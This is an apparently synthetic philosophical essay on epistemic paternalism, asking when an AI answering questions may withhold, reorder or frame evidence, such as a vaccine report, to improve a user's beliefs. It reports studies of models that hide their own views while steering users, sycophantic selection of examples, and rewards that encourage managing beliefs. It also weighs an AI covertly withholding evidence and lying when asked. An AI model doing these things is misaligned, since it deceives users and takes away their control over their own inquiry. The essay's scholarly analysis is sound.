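# Epistemic paternalism and when an AI may shape a person's beliefs for their own benefit

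## What epistemic paternalism is and how it arises when an AI answers questions

Paternalism means limiting a person's choices, without that person's consent, for their own good. A spouse who hides the cake from a partner on a diet is a mild case. Epistemic paternalism is the kind in which someone interferes with another person's inquiry so that the other person ends up with truer or better-founded beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991. His main example was judges who keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury. Philosophers have since applied the term to teaching, medicine, advertising and social media. It also fits AI systems that answer questions. Like a human adviser, an AI system often chooses most of what the asker reads on the matter, and the asker can't easily see what is missing.

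The difficulty grows out of a goal that looks harmless, which is to build an AI that leaves people better informed. A reader can draw a false conclusion from true sentences, so developers with this goal look at what the reader believes afterwards as well as whether each sentence is true. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. A language model writes a text, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model receives the reward R = log p, where p is the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. The average reward is highest only when the reader's forecast matches the true probabilities.

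A reader who overreacts to anecdotes might put 60% on the correct answer about some harmless chemical after seeing all the evidence, but 90% if one alarming but true story is left out. The rewards are log 0.6 (about −0.51) and log 0.9 (about −0.11), so training would favour the text without the story. Band and colleagues designed the reward to make models state their doubts openly, in phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...", but it depends only on the reader's final forecast, not on how the reader reached it or whether they asked to see everything.

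*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) uses the same structure in its model, where an AI supplies arguments to persuade a human, who scores 1 if their final answer matches the true state of the world and 0 otherwise. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives an informal test for incentives, under which a system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward the system receives in training. By that test, any reward that depends on the asker's beliefs creates an incentive to manage those beliefs by whatever means work.

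Older writing on question-answering AI addressed a different danger. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) feared that such a system would manipulate its users through its answers to gain control over the world. One of their remedies was a system that chooses each answer as if nobody would read it, so that its reward does not depend on the reader's response. Band and colleagues make the reward depend on the reader again, with good reason, since a correct answer that misleads its reader has not informed anyone. The resulting problem can arise even when the system is helpful, as long as its readers sometimes weigh evidence badly.

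### The definition

In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, the philosopher Jackson considers four definitions and rejects each of the first three because it handles some cases badly. The first, which she takes from Goldman and Kirk Lougheed, defines epistemic paternalism as withholding evidence from someone, without their consent, to make them more likely to believe truths or avoid errors. This aim presupposes veritism, the view that true belief and the avoidance of false belief are the only epistemic goods worth having for their own sake, which many philosophers reject. For example, an AI tutor might not confirm a student's lucky guess so that the student will work out the proof. The student may gain few true beliefs this way, but they gain understanding. Jackson's second definition therefore refers to the person's "own epistemic good", which can include justified belief, knowledge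 or understanding, without ranking them.

"Withholding evidence" is also too narrow. Someone who tells a friend the ending of a film after the friend asked not to hear it gives them a true belief against their wishes, without withholding anything. A doctor who tells a patient about a condition the patient preferred not to know about does the same with more at stake. A teacher can also change how students weigh evidence without changing the evidence itself, for instance by praising simple theories and never mentioning that explanatory power counts too. The third definition therefore replaces "withholding evidence" with interfering with someone's inquiry, which includes both gathering evidence and forming beliefs from it.

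Jackson also departs from two earlier writers over consent. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, defines a paternalistic practice as one that does not consult people about whether they want the interference, and Jackson finds the same condition in Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, the main defender of epistemic paternalism after Goldman. She thinks this condition is too weak. Suppose an AI asks, "May I leave out reports that would probably mislead you?", the asker replies "No", and the AI leaves them out anyway. Under the consultation condition this is not paternalism, because the AI consulted the asker. That is absurd, since the asker did not consent. Other writers blur the distinction between consultation and consent. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, describe Ahlstrom-Vij's condition as acting without consulting the person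 "or receiving" their consent, while Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, refers only to consent.

The fourth definition is meant to handle a less obvious counterexample. Suppose you write a book on the philosophy of mind, a professor assigns it, and some students change their views and are better off for it. You have affected their inquiry, and they never agreed to your writing the book, but writing a book is not paternalism. Jackson tries several repairs. She suggests that paternalism has to be intentional, though it need not aim at anyone in particular, as when a government walls off a dangerous stretch of a mountain path without a specific hiker in mind. Consent may also apply to reading the book rather than to writing it, since a student who takes it from the library shelf has agreed to read it. Finally, interference ranges from a neighbour telling you about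 their day to lying, threats and brainwashing, and the mildest cases hardly count as paternalism. With these repairs, epistemic paternalism is an intentional and significant interference with someone's inquiry, made without that person's consent and for their own epistemic good. Jackson calls something close to this promising, but admits that "significant" and "consent" still need to be clarified.

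Each of these conditions needs some care when an AI gives the answer. People disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything, but one can instead consider the developers' intentions, or whether training gave the system an incentive to shift beliefs. On either approach, a rule that suppresses certain reports for every user looks much like the wall on the mountain path. Typing a question resembles taking the book off the shelf, in that the asker consents to receive an answer and presumably to some selection. It is much less clear that the asker consents to a filter they know nothing about.

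Epistemic paternalism must aim at the person's own good, which excludes much of what AI systems now do to beliefs. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six current models. It first forced each model to pick a side, then presented the same question as a user would, with the user leaning one way or the other. When the user leaned against the model's side, 46% of the replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned with it. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% never disclosed that the model had a view of its own. This is a significant amount of hidden influence on inquiry, but it isn't paternalistic, because the questions had no correct answers and the tilt followed the model's side, not any estimate of what would improve the user's beliefs.

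### Forms of interference

Withholding information is the familiar form of epistemic paternalism. For example, when a user asks for the studies on a drug, an AI might say nothing false but leave out the one that the user will probably misread.

Giving people information they don't want can also be paternalistic. Bullock's examples are health education aimed at people who would rather not hear it, and medical results given to patients who claim a right not to know. An AI does something similar when it adds a paragraph on the risks of red meat to a recipe after the user told it to leave that out. Giving someone information they have refused is very different from giving them information they simply didn't request. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether assistants support human agency, includes simulated users who submit a dense paragraph containing one piece of misinformation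 and make no explicit request. It counts correcting the error as support for the user's agency. That seems right when the user hasn't objected to being corrected, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when the user has.

The answerer can also keep all the information but change its order. People's conclusions often depend on what they read first, and Jackson cites research suggesting that patients choose better between treatments when the most important information comes first. Philosophers call such arrangements epistemic nudges and treat them as a special case, because every answer has to begin somewhere. Similarly, the answerer can interfere with how the asker weighs the evidence, for example by opening a reply about a diet with the claim that only randomised trials count, knowing which conclusion the trials support.

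Teachers present Newton's mechanics as the complete account of motion so that students will later find quantum mechanics easier. This is a respectable practice, but Bullock counts it as deceptive interference. An AI tutor can do the same. An AI that answers "there are no such reports" when there are some is also interfering deceptively.

Bullock argues that coercion can influence what people believe, even though nobody can believe something on command, because a threat can make them do things that produce the belief. With a gun to your head, you would at least read the literature claiming that the prime minister is a clone. A chatbot could apply milder pressure by refusing to finish someone's tax return until they had read its correction of their views on inflation. An AI agent that manages a person's email and calendar would have more leverage.

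### Competence and motive

Bullock distinguishes soft from hard epistemic paternalism by the competence of the person being interfered with. Soft paternalism applies to people whom the interferer judges unable to decide about their own inquiry, such as young children. Hard paternalism overrides the decisions of people whose decisions deserve respect. Most adults who consult an AI are in this second group, so most of the dispute is about hard paternalism.

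The line depends on someone's judgement, which can go wrong in a predictable way. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, describe work by Aude Bandini on patients who do not follow medical advice. Doctors tend to explain the refusal by ignorance, irrationality or stress, and so treat disagreement with the expert as evidence that the patient is unfit to disagree. An AI that took "don't argue with me" as a sign of impaired judgement would repeat the mistake. People can also move from one side of the line to the other. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a study of how language models respond to vulnerable users, treats vulnerability as something that emerges in a particular situation rather than a stable trait, which suggests that the same person might need different treatment from one week to the next.

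Cases also differ by motive. An interference is pure ("unmixed", in Bullock's terms) if it is done only to improve the person's beliefs, and mixed if it is also done for other reasons. Jackson doubts that pure cases are common. A judge who keeps evidence from a jury wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed, and would probably lose interest in correcting the jurors' false beliefs if those beliefs somehow led to better verdicts. Schools teach children about drugs so that they won't use them. An occasional pure case is a professor who wants students to understand the debate over abstract objects for its own sake. Jackson sees a dilemma here. If only pure cases count, philosophers are analysing something that almost never happens, but if mixed cases count too, it is unclear why the subject needs its own theory apart from ordinary paternalism. Bullock presses a related dilemma against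 anyone who wants to justify the practice.

Some definitions of epistemic paternalism include interference with mixed motives. The one Bullock quotes allows the purpose to be epistemic "exclusively or not", and Joly Chock and Matheson require only that the interferer act "at least in part" to improve the person's beliefs. Jackson's claim that including mixed motives would be out of step with the literature therefore looks overstated. The broader definition is also more useful for advice about vaccines or medical tests, where people care about health as well as beliefs.

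AI complicates Jackson's doubt. The reward in Band and colleagues' method depends on the accuracy of the reader's forecast and nothing else about the reader, so it is closer to a purely epistemic motive than almost any human adviser's motive is. But the researchers' own purpose was partly practical. They wanted people to make better decisions, and they chose to reward accurate forecasts because forecasts were easier to score than the decisions themselves.

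An assistant designed to do more than inform people can also be paternalistic in the ordinary sense. *Position* (2026) argues for language models optimised for users' well-being, and asks how an assistant can offer guidance without becoming paternalistic. A model that pursued only well-being might have reason to leave a comforting false belief in place. That would be paternalism, but not epistemic paternalism, because the person would end up worse informed. The written rules that guide training can also leave unclear how far a model may manage a person's beliefs. The specification in *SIGMA* (2026) asks a model to be "non-paternalistically helpful", to make risks clear and then to respect the person's choice. This protects the person's decision but gives less guidance on the beliefs behind it, and making risks clear could itself mean telling people things they asked not to hear.

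### Selecting and interfering

Every answer leaves things out. Someone who asks for five lines on sleep research wants most of it omitted, and Jackson points out that we all constantly withhold evidence from almost everyone around us without being paternalists. Selection can even be part of informing people well, as the philosopher Stephen John argues in a chapter on machine-learning predictions of disease. In Bernal and Axtell's summary of the chapter, good informing "requires careful curation" and an understanding of what the person needs.

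Whether an omission is paternalistic depends on why the answerer leaves the item out and whether the asker has agreed to it. Dropping a study because it repeats two others is selection, but dropping it because the asker would draw the wrong conclusion is managing a belief. A rough test is whether the item would still be missing if the asker were certain to read it correctly. An asker who writes "leave out anything that would only confuse me" has consented to the filter, much as scientists accept blinded experiments that hide information from them. Without consent, as Bernal and Axtell observe, people often do not know that the interference is happening, who designed it or why, so they cannot object to it.

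An AI that selects what to show a user can do damage even without a paternal motive. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an AI that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis instead of drawing them from the world. A perfectly rational user who takes the examples for a fair sample grows more and more confident in the hypothesis, even if every example is true. This is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and it serves nobody's epistemic good. If the AI instead picked examples to fit the truth, again without telling the user, it would be using the same mechanism for epistemic paternalism.

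### Four cases

The cases below differ in what the asker has said, how much is at stake and how competent the asker seems.

1. *The misleading item.* A parent asks for all the evidence on a vaccine and adds, "Leave nothing out." The material includes one accurate report that several children fell ill in the week after their injections. About as many children of that age fall ill in any week, but the parent has already cited two similar stories as proof of harm and will probably read this one the same way. The answerer could drop the report, place it last, explain the background rate beside it, or simply include it. The parent is competent, so dropping it would be hard paternalism.

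2. *The unwanted correction.* An asker wants ten quiz questions about Australia. The message gives Sydney as the capital and ends, "and don't argue with me." The capital is Canberra. A correction would take one sentence, and little depends on it beyond the quiz and the asker's own belief.

3. *The unwanted knowledge.* An asker uploads a genetic report and wants to know one thing, whether they carry the variant that lets adults digest milk. The same file shows a variant that sharply raises the risk of a serious disease. The asker has not mentioned disease at all. They may have missed that page, or they may have read it and decided to look no further. Unlike Bullock's patient, they have not claimed a right not to know.

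4. *The impaired judgement.* Over three weeks an asker's messages move from trouble sleeping to the conviction that a radio presenter is sending them private instructions. They paste in a transcript of last night's programme, ask for help finding the code, and forbid any mention of doctors. This is a candidate for soft paternalism, though the answerer has only the messages to go on. *Adaptive Capitulation* describes the general bind: a direct response to the request may enable harm, and overriding what the person says they want undermines their autonomy and their trust. The transcript is genuine, and anyone who searches a text that long for a pattern will find one.

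## The case for interfering when it makes beliefs more accurate

The obvious objection to leaving out the vaccine report is that the answerer withheld relevant evidence. This objection assumes that anyone who controls another person's evidence should, from a purely epistemic point of view, supply everything relevant that they can with almost no effort or expense. Goldman (1991) thinks this norm is plausible but mistaken, and that respectable institutions break it all the time. The norm seems to follow from a view philosophers commonly hold, that a rational person bases beliefs on all the evidence they have and collects more whenever that is easy to do. If so, a judge who controls what a juror hears should pass on all the relevant evidence that is easy to supply. An AI with thirty studies to hand is in much the same position as the judge, because adding one more paragraph takes almost no effort.

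### Juries, schools and the news

American judges keep hearsay, past convictions and testimony about a defendant's character from juries, even when the evidence is relevant. The Federal Rules of Evidence, enacted in 1975, let a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's explanation that the people who wrote the rules wanted to protect jurors from their own "folly", as parents put dangerous toys out of reach.

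The reasoning doesn't require jurors to be childish. Goldman draws on the legal scholar Richard Lempert, who measures evidence by its likelihood ratio. This is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. An old burglary conviction might have a ratio only slightly above 1 in a new burglary case, while jurors treat it as 10. If jurors weighed every item correctly, they could expect free evidence to help them or make no difference, and the norm would stand. But if they misweigh an item in a predictable direction, a judge who wants them to reach the truth has a reason to exclude it. Goldman is a veritist, so he judges such a practice by how accurate the resulting beliefs are.

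His other examples come from outside the courts. Schools leave discredited theories out of the curriculum, and as Joly Chock and Matheson point out, nobody asks the students first. Governments restrict what advertisers may claim, partly because consumers have little chance to check the claims themselves. News editors don't report every claim about an election or an epidemic. These examples make interference look ordinary, but they support different kinds of it. Advertising rules mostly remove false or deceptive claims, whereas courts remove accurate information that people are likely to misread. An AI that dropped the vaccine report would be doing something much closer to what courts do.

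Goldman attached conditions to epistemic paternalism. Bernal and Axtell list his concerns about the status and power of whoever holds the control, the extent of that control, and citizens' rights against it. Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* quotes his further requirement that "we must have grounds for taking the agent to be an expert", though Croce doubts that expertise is the right qualification. These restrictions matter a good deal for AI, because one company's system may answer questions on every subject for hundreds of millions of people, whereas a judge controls the evidence on one question for twelve jurors.

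### The argument from overconfidence

Goldman's examples suggest that withholding evidence can help people, but they do not explain why anyone should do it without consent, since people who weigh evidence badly could ask for help. Ahlstrom-Vij tries to provide that explanation in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013).

Ahlstrom-Vij starts from the finding that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning and overestimate how well they reason, including how well they avoid those mistakes. As a result, we can see why other people should take advice and use reasoning aids, but we tend not to see why we should do so ourselves. If an aid is merely offered, many of the people who need it will therefore not use it. He concludes that we are sometimes justified in constraining someone's inquiry without their consent, for their own epistemic good.

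A health department might require doctors to use statistical prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis. This would constrain which information doctors collect, whereas the rules of evidence constrain which information jurors may see. On this argument, making the models optional would not be enough, because doctors who overestimate their own clinical judgement need the models most and are also the most likely to overrule them on a hunch. Urging everyone to try harder would not help either. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Esoteric Reliabilism* cites empirical results suggesting that people committed to forming beliefs reliably become overconfident and second-guess rules of thumb that would have served them well.

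If people are poor judges of when they need help, then a parent's refusal of help by writing "Leave nothing out" is little evidence of whether that parent needs it. An overconfident parent would write those words, but so would one who reads statistics well. To know which parent is asking, the answerer needs other evidence, such as the two earlier stories that this parent cited as proof of harm.

The argument has a larger gap where it moves from people not using optional aids to their needing outside constraint. Doctors can leave an optional model switched off, but an AI can state the background rate of childhood illness right after the report, where the parent will read it without having to admit to needing it. The parent may still dismiss it. But the argument depends on evidence that people dismiss explanations placed in front of them, and the finding that people don't seek out help doesn't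 quite show that.

Judges, health officials and AI developers are prone to overconfidence too, so they will find it easier to see why others need correcting than why they do. Ahlstrom-Vij's view can accommodate this, because he doesn't let interferers rely on their own conviction that they know best.

### Two conditions for interfering

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes two conditions and holds that an interference which meets both is justified.

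The *alignment condition* requires the interferer's epistemic reasons to line up with the non-epistemic ones, so considerations such as justice, welfare and liberty must either also favour the interference or be neutral about it. The jury rule meets this condition because keeping an old conviction from jurors improves their beliefs about the case and also protects the defendant from an unjust verdict. Bullock quotes Ahlstrom-Vij's own example of interference that fails the condition, in which a government controls the news media, the schools and every other public body, and uses that control to remove all misleading information. This might do "epistemic wonders" for the citizens, but there would still be strong reasons not to let any government have that much power.

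Under this condition, the interferer needs to know only whether each reason favors or opposes interfering, not how much true belief is worth compared with justice or happiness. But even a slight reason against interfering blocks this justification. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that strong epistemic reasons may sometimes outweigh a weak non-epistemic one, so an interference that fails the condition could still be justified, though he regards such cases as unusual. Bullock argues that such cases are the norm because people have a claim to decide for themselves.

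The *burden-of-proof condition* requires would-be interferers to be able to make a case that, on the available evidence, it is "highly likely that everyone does or will benefit" from the interference, compared with the relevant alternatives. Randomisation in clinical trials easily meets this condition. Researchers who chose which patients received a drug could mistake differences between the patients for effects of the drug, and there is ample evidence that random assignment helps to prevent this. Ahlstrom-Vij counts the practice as paternalism towards the researchers. Pang (2024), in *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology*, reasonably objects that researchers who design a randomised trial have agreed to it, but the example still illustrates the standard of proof well.

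Bullock gives an example of someone who means well but fails the condition. This person believes that a malevolent force reverses whatever they tell other people, so they tell you that smoking is harmless, expecting you to end up believing that it is harmful. They are trying to improve your beliefs but have no good evidence that they will succeed. Most failures are more ordinary. For example, a teacher who removes a book from the reading list because it might confuse somebody is acting on a guess about the students, without good reason to think that every one of them will benefit.

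Philosophers disagree about how strictly to take "everyone." Pang observes that Ahlstrom-Vij states the condition broadly but seems to apply it more narrowly, asking how likely the interference is to achieve its aim in the people it affects. Croce thinks even the narrower version is too demanding for everyday life. He borrows an example from Pritchard in which a parent hides a joke history book from a gullible child. The parent has no statistics about such books but doesn't need them, because they know the child. Croce would accept robust reasons for thinking that the particular person will benefit, which raises the problem of who could have such reasons.

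### The misleading item in numbers

The verdict on the vaccine report depends on the phrase "compared with the relevant alternatives", as some arithmetic shows.

Let P be the claim that the vaccine is safe, and suppose P is true. The parent starts undecided, at even odds. The first item of evidence, E1, is a study that found no extra illness among vaccinated children, and it favours P by 4 to 1. The second, E2, is the report of the children who fell ill. Suppose slightly more children fell ill than chance would predict, so the report counts against P by 2 to 1, but the parent treats it as if it counted against P by 16 to 1.

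To combine the items, one multiplies the odds. Correct weighing gives 4 to 2, or 2 to 1 in favour of P, which is a credence of 0.67. If the answerer supplies both items without comment, the parent arrives at 4 to 16, a credence of 0.20. If the answerer withholds E2, the parent stays at 4 to 1, or 0.80. On these numbers, the paternalist is right that withholding E2 makes the parent's belief much more accurate, since it leaves their credence 0.13 too high, while full disclosure leaves it 0.47 too low.

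Whether withholding the report makes the parent's belief more accurate depends on how badly they would misread it. If the parent reads E2 as r to 1 against P, disclosure produces a credence of 4/(4 + r). The correct credence is 2/3, and withholding leaves the parent at 4/5, which is too high by 2/15. Disclosure produces a larger error only if 4/(4 + r) is below 2/3 − 2/15 = 8/15, which means r > 3.5. So withholding brings the parent closer to the correct credence only if they would read a 2-to-1 item as stronger than 3.5 to 1. A parent who reads it as 3 to 1 ends up at 0.57 and is better off seeing the report.

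A third option is to include E2 with a note on how much weight it deserves. The note, which does not have to work perfectly, would explain how many children of that age fall ill in any week and how small the excess was.

| What the parent receives | How they read E2 | Credence in P | Distance from 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 only | not seen | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| E1 and E2 | 16 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| E1, E2 and a weak note | 8 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
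| E1, E2 and a fairly good note | 3.5 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| E1, E2 and a perfect note | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

Once the note brings the reading down to 3.5 to 1, disclosure does as well as withholding, and below that it generally does better. Even if the note persuades the parent to ignore the report altogether, they end up at 0.80, where withholding would have left them. Disclosure with the note does worse than withholding only if the note fails to bring the reading down to 3.5 to 1, or if it leads the parent to take the report as evidence that the vaccine is safe. Jeremy Bentham argued similarly in 1827 that courts should admit nearly all relevant evidence and instruct the people who decide the case on how to treat it.

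The threshold depends on the withheld item's true weight as evidence. The paternalist's case is strongest if the children fell ill at exactly the background rate. The report would then carry no weight, and withholding it would leave the parent at the correct credence of 0.80. Any misreading would favour withholding, and a note would have to prevent misreading completely to do as well. If E2 instead counted 4 to 1 against P, the correct credence would be 0.50, and withholding would do better only if the parent read the item as stronger than 16 to 1 against P. Withholding is therefore most defensible for items that are alarming to read but nearly worthless as evidence.

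An answerer who cares about accuracy across cases should aim for the credence that the evidence supports, 0.67, even though P is true in this case and a credence of 1 would be the most accurate. If only confidence in this one truth mattered, the answerer should withhold E2 even from a parent who would read it perfectly, because 0.80 is closer to 1 than 0.67 is. But the answerer, too, has only E1 and E2 as evidence. Across a large number of cases with this evidence, P would be false in a third, and withholding E2 would make people too confident every time. Under the logarithmic reward that Band and colleagues use, readers who weigh both items correctly would average −0.64, and readers who see only E1 would average −0.69.

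An answerer also rarely knows how a given person will read an item. Suppose 30 parents in 100 read E2 as 16 to 1 and the other 70 read it correctly. The average error is 0.14 if the answerer discloses E2 without a note and 0.13 if the answerer withholds it. Withholding gives the lower average error whenever more than 2 in 7 parents (about 29%) misread E2 this way. But in this example it makes 30 people more accurate and 70 less accurate than disclosure would. Someone who cares only about the average would accept that, but it fails Ahlstrom-Vij's requirement, at least as he words it, that everyone should benefit.

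### What the argument would license an AI to do

In its strongest form, the defenders' case would allow an AI to leave out the vaccine report without telling the parent if certain conditions were met. There would have to be evidence that parents like this one greatly overestimate the strength of such reports, and that adding a note does not correct this enough. There could also be no non-epistemic reason against the omission. Developers could in principle get the evidence by showing different versions of an answer to large groups of volunteers and measuring the resulting beliefs, which most teachers and parents cannot do. Ahlstrom-Vij wrote his burden-of-proof condition with large-scale practices in mind, so an AI that applies one rule to millions of conversations fits it well in that respect.

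The alignment condition is harder to meet. The parent is making a decision about their own child and has asked to see everything. If either fact gives the answerer even a weak reason not to withhold the report, the condition fails, and the answerer can withhold it only in exceptional cases, where strong epistemic reasons outweigh the reasons against. With a good note available, it is difficult to see what those epistemic reasons would be.

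The argument is stronger when the person asking is judging somebody else. Suppose a recruiter asks an AI to summarise fifty job applications, and the AI leaves out the applicants' photographs because recruiters who see them make worse predictions about performance. The question is fixed, the evidence of bias could be checked, and fairness to the applicants supports the omission. The recruiter may have some claim to see the photographs, but it is weaker than the parent's claim to see the vaccine report. Still, telling the recruiter about the omission would probably have no downside.

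This argument also supports telling people some things they don't want to hear. Correcting the quiz-writer who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will almost certainly make their beliefs more accurate, and the only objection is that they asked not to be argued with. The reasoning about overconfidence is most persuasive for the asker who hears instructions in a radio programme, since they may be unable to see that anything is wrong. But the burden of proof is also harder to meet in that case, because showing from three weeks of messages what will help this person is much more difficult than showing that most people overrate vivid stories.

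Pritchard gives a further reason to doubt that defenders of paternalism should favour withholding. He accepts that epistemic paternalism can be justified, but argues that understanding is worth more than an accumulation of true beliefs. The two can conflict, because hiding a confusing fact may preserve someone's true beliefs while depriving them of what they need to understand their situation. The parent who never sees the report has a roughly accurate credence for the moment, but one who learns why there are always some children who fall ill in the week after an injection can also deal with the next report, which may come from a neighbour rather than an AI. Pritchard adds that interference which builds understanding can increase a person's freedom in the long run, even if it restricts it now. This supports some paternalism, such as a tutor holding back an answer, but in the vaccine case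 it favours the note.

### From the courtroom to a private conversation

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the jury example, so it matters how far that example generalizes. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, treats it as settled that such interference is justified in trials and similar narrow searches for a fact, but he is much less willing to extend that justification to other cases.

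Courts differ from conversations with an AI in ways that bear on the justification for withholding evidence. Anyone can read the rules of evidence. Lawyers for both sides usually know what the judge has excluded and can argue about it, and a convicted defendant can appeal. Jurors know they will not hear everything. They are also deciding somebody else's fate, and Goldman noted that the main beneficiary of the rules is the defendant. When an AI leaves a report out of its answer to a parent, there is no opposing lawyer who knows about the omission and can contest it, and no higher court to review it. The belief at stake is also the parent's own.

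Most people would not object to some private, unannounced withholding, as in an example from Simpson. He suspects that a student paid someone to write an essay, and asks a colleague what she makes of the evidence. He doesn't mention that the student became defensive when questioned, because this is easy to misinterpret and her opinion will be more reliable without it. No rule or appeal is involved. But the colleague is helping with Simpson's question, and he can add the missing detail once he has her opinion, whereas the parent is asking their own question and has nobody to add the detail later.

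Private inquiries also tend to change direction. In another of Simpson's examples, you hear a stranger in a library say that she wants to learn about the Vietnam War, and you hide the one unreliable book before she reaches the shelf. This seems helpful as long as her question stays the same. If she becomes interested in how the war was reported, the bad book might be just what she needs. Jurors, by contrast, are given a fixed question and can't switch to another one halfway through the trial. Simpson advises asking the person what they want to find out, which an AI can do in one line.

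The most important difference is that a person who suspects an AI of withholding something can ask it. Jurors can know that past convictions are excluded without defeating the rule's purpose, because they cannot make the judge tell them about this defendant. A parent can type, "Did you leave anything out?", and the AI must then either admit it, which undoes the benefit, or lie. Hidden withholding in a conversation can therefore easily lead to outright deception, and the defence of jury rules does not justify judges lying to jurors. Withholding also gives people reason to doubt other answers, because once they know that an AI drops items that might mislead them, they may wonder whether any answer without bad news is complete.

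Allen, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence*, argue against the long-standing view that evidence law promotes accuracy by treating jurors paternalistically. In their account, the law requires only minimal rationality and leaves the accuracy of the verdict to the contest between the two sides. They conclude that criminal defendants should have more access to evidence. If they are right, the courtroom is mostly an example of accuracy through open argument, which would weaken the suggestion that a successful institution works by controlling the evidence people see. It wouldn't refute Goldman, because keeping a prejudicial prior conviction from a jury may still lead to better verdicts, whatever the law's general purpose.

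An AI could copy the court's safeguards as well as its exclusions. The developer could publish a rule about clusters of illness that match the background rate, let outside researchers test it, and have the AI mention in its answer that it had left out one report under the rule. To match the court fully, the AI would also have to refuse to show the report on request, which is hard to justify when the person asking is a competent adult making their own decision. If it did show the report, the parent could see everything, and there would be very little interference left to defend.

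## The case for steering by framing and emphasis

An AI can give the parent who wrote "Leave nothing out" every item on the vaccine and still influence what they conclude. It might open with the study that found no extra illness, put the report of the sick children near the end, and say that 988 of 1,000 children were well the following week rather than that 12 fell ill. These are epistemic nudges. If the parent then asks whether the AI left anything out, it can truthfully answer no, so nudges avoid the main practical problem with hidden withholding. A question such as "Why did you put that report last?" could still be awkward.

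### Something has to come first

The best-known argument for nudging is that nobody can avoid it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term "nudge" in 2008, used the example of a cafeteria. Customers take more of whatever sits at eye level, and some food has to sit there, so it may as well be fruit. By the same argument, an AI answering a question about a vaccine has to put something first, so it may as well be whatever most benefits the reader.

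This is true, but it doesn't show that an answerer may choose the order for its effect on belief. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* (2021), Grundmann accepts that irrelevant influences on us may be unavoidable, but points out that intentional nudging is avoidable. An AI could list studies by date, by size or at random. Any of these orders might sway the reader, but the AI would not have picked it for that reason. Ballot papers have the same problem, since some candidate has to be listed first and gains a small advantage from it. Australian officials draw lots to set the order, rather than putting the best candidate first.

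It's fair to reply that officials should be neutral between candidates, while an AI shouldn't be neutral between true and false beliefs about a vaccine. But the argument then depends on the AI knowing the truth and being entitled to promote it, and the fact that any order will influence people supports neither claim. At most, it shows that people can't reasonably demand an answer whose order doesn't influence them, though they can still object to the AI's reason for choosing that order.

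### Framing a risk without hiding it

The philosopher Kengo Miyazono defends a milder form of epistemic paternalism, which he calls epistemic libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because it blocks no inquiry, and paternalist because it is a deliberate attempt to improve people's beliefs. Suppose a health authority wants to counter groundless fears about a vaccine. It could restrict access to information about rare, tragic side effects, or leave everything available and describe the vaccine in positive terms, such as how many people it will save. Restricting access changes the evidence people have, while framing changes only the context in which they judge it. Miyazono thinks framing has an advantage, other things being equal, because people remain free to look into whatever they like. He adds that hiding side effects might push some people towards conspiracy theories.

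Miyazono doesn't count rearranging search results as a nudge if it makes some information very hard to find, because the effort of finding it becomes a real obstacle. By the same reasoning, an AI that put the report of the sick children in the fortieth paragraph would be hiding it. Explanations aren't nudges either, because they add evidence. The case for including a note on the background rate of illness therefore doesn't depend on whether nudging is acceptable.

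Miyazono cites Altay and Mercier's *Framing Messages for Vaccination Supporters* (2020) as evidence that framing matters. The paper reports seven experiments with 2,761 people in the United States and United Kingdom, which compared positive and negative wordings of the same fact. One pair of statements was that 999 in 1,000 people had no severe side effects after a vaccine, or that 1 in 1,000 did. Another was that 90% of medical scientists thought vaccines safe, or that 10% did not. Participants found the positive versions more plausible, were more willing to pass them on, and reported more positive attitudes towards vaccination after reading them. But all of them already supported vaccination, and a more positive attitude is not necessarily more accurate, since it could move a reader towards what the evidence supports or past it.

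*Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* (2022), a randomised trial with 8,998 participants, came closer to measuring beliefs. Adding the label "very low risk" beside the numerical risk raised willingness to take the vaccine by 3.0 percentage points. Adding a comparison with deaths in motor vehicles raised it by 2.4 points, and adding both raised it by 6.1. The researchers found evidence that the label and the comparison both worked by making people think the vaccine was safer. However, comparing a risk with road deaths tells people something about its size, so part of this trial arguably tested an explanation rather than a nudge in Miyazono's sense.

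### The irrationality objection

Miyazono thinks the most urgent objection to epistemic nudges is that they produce irrational beliefs. Saying that 12 children in 1,000 fell ill is equivalent to saying that 988 did not, so a parent whose view of the vaccine depends on which version they read is responding to something irrelevant. Withholding the report can look better by comparison, because a parent who never sees it and concludes from the other studies that the vaccine is safe may have reasoned well from the evidence they had.

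Defenders of ordinary nudges can accept some irrationality, since an employee who saves for retirement only because the employer enrolled everyone automatically will still have a pension. This defense is much less attractive for epistemic nudges, because their whole purpose is to improve what people believe.

Miyazono therefore proposes two conditions, which he thinks are jointly sufficient to justify an epistemic nudge:

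- **Veridicality:** the person is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
- **Not more irrationality:** the person is no more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

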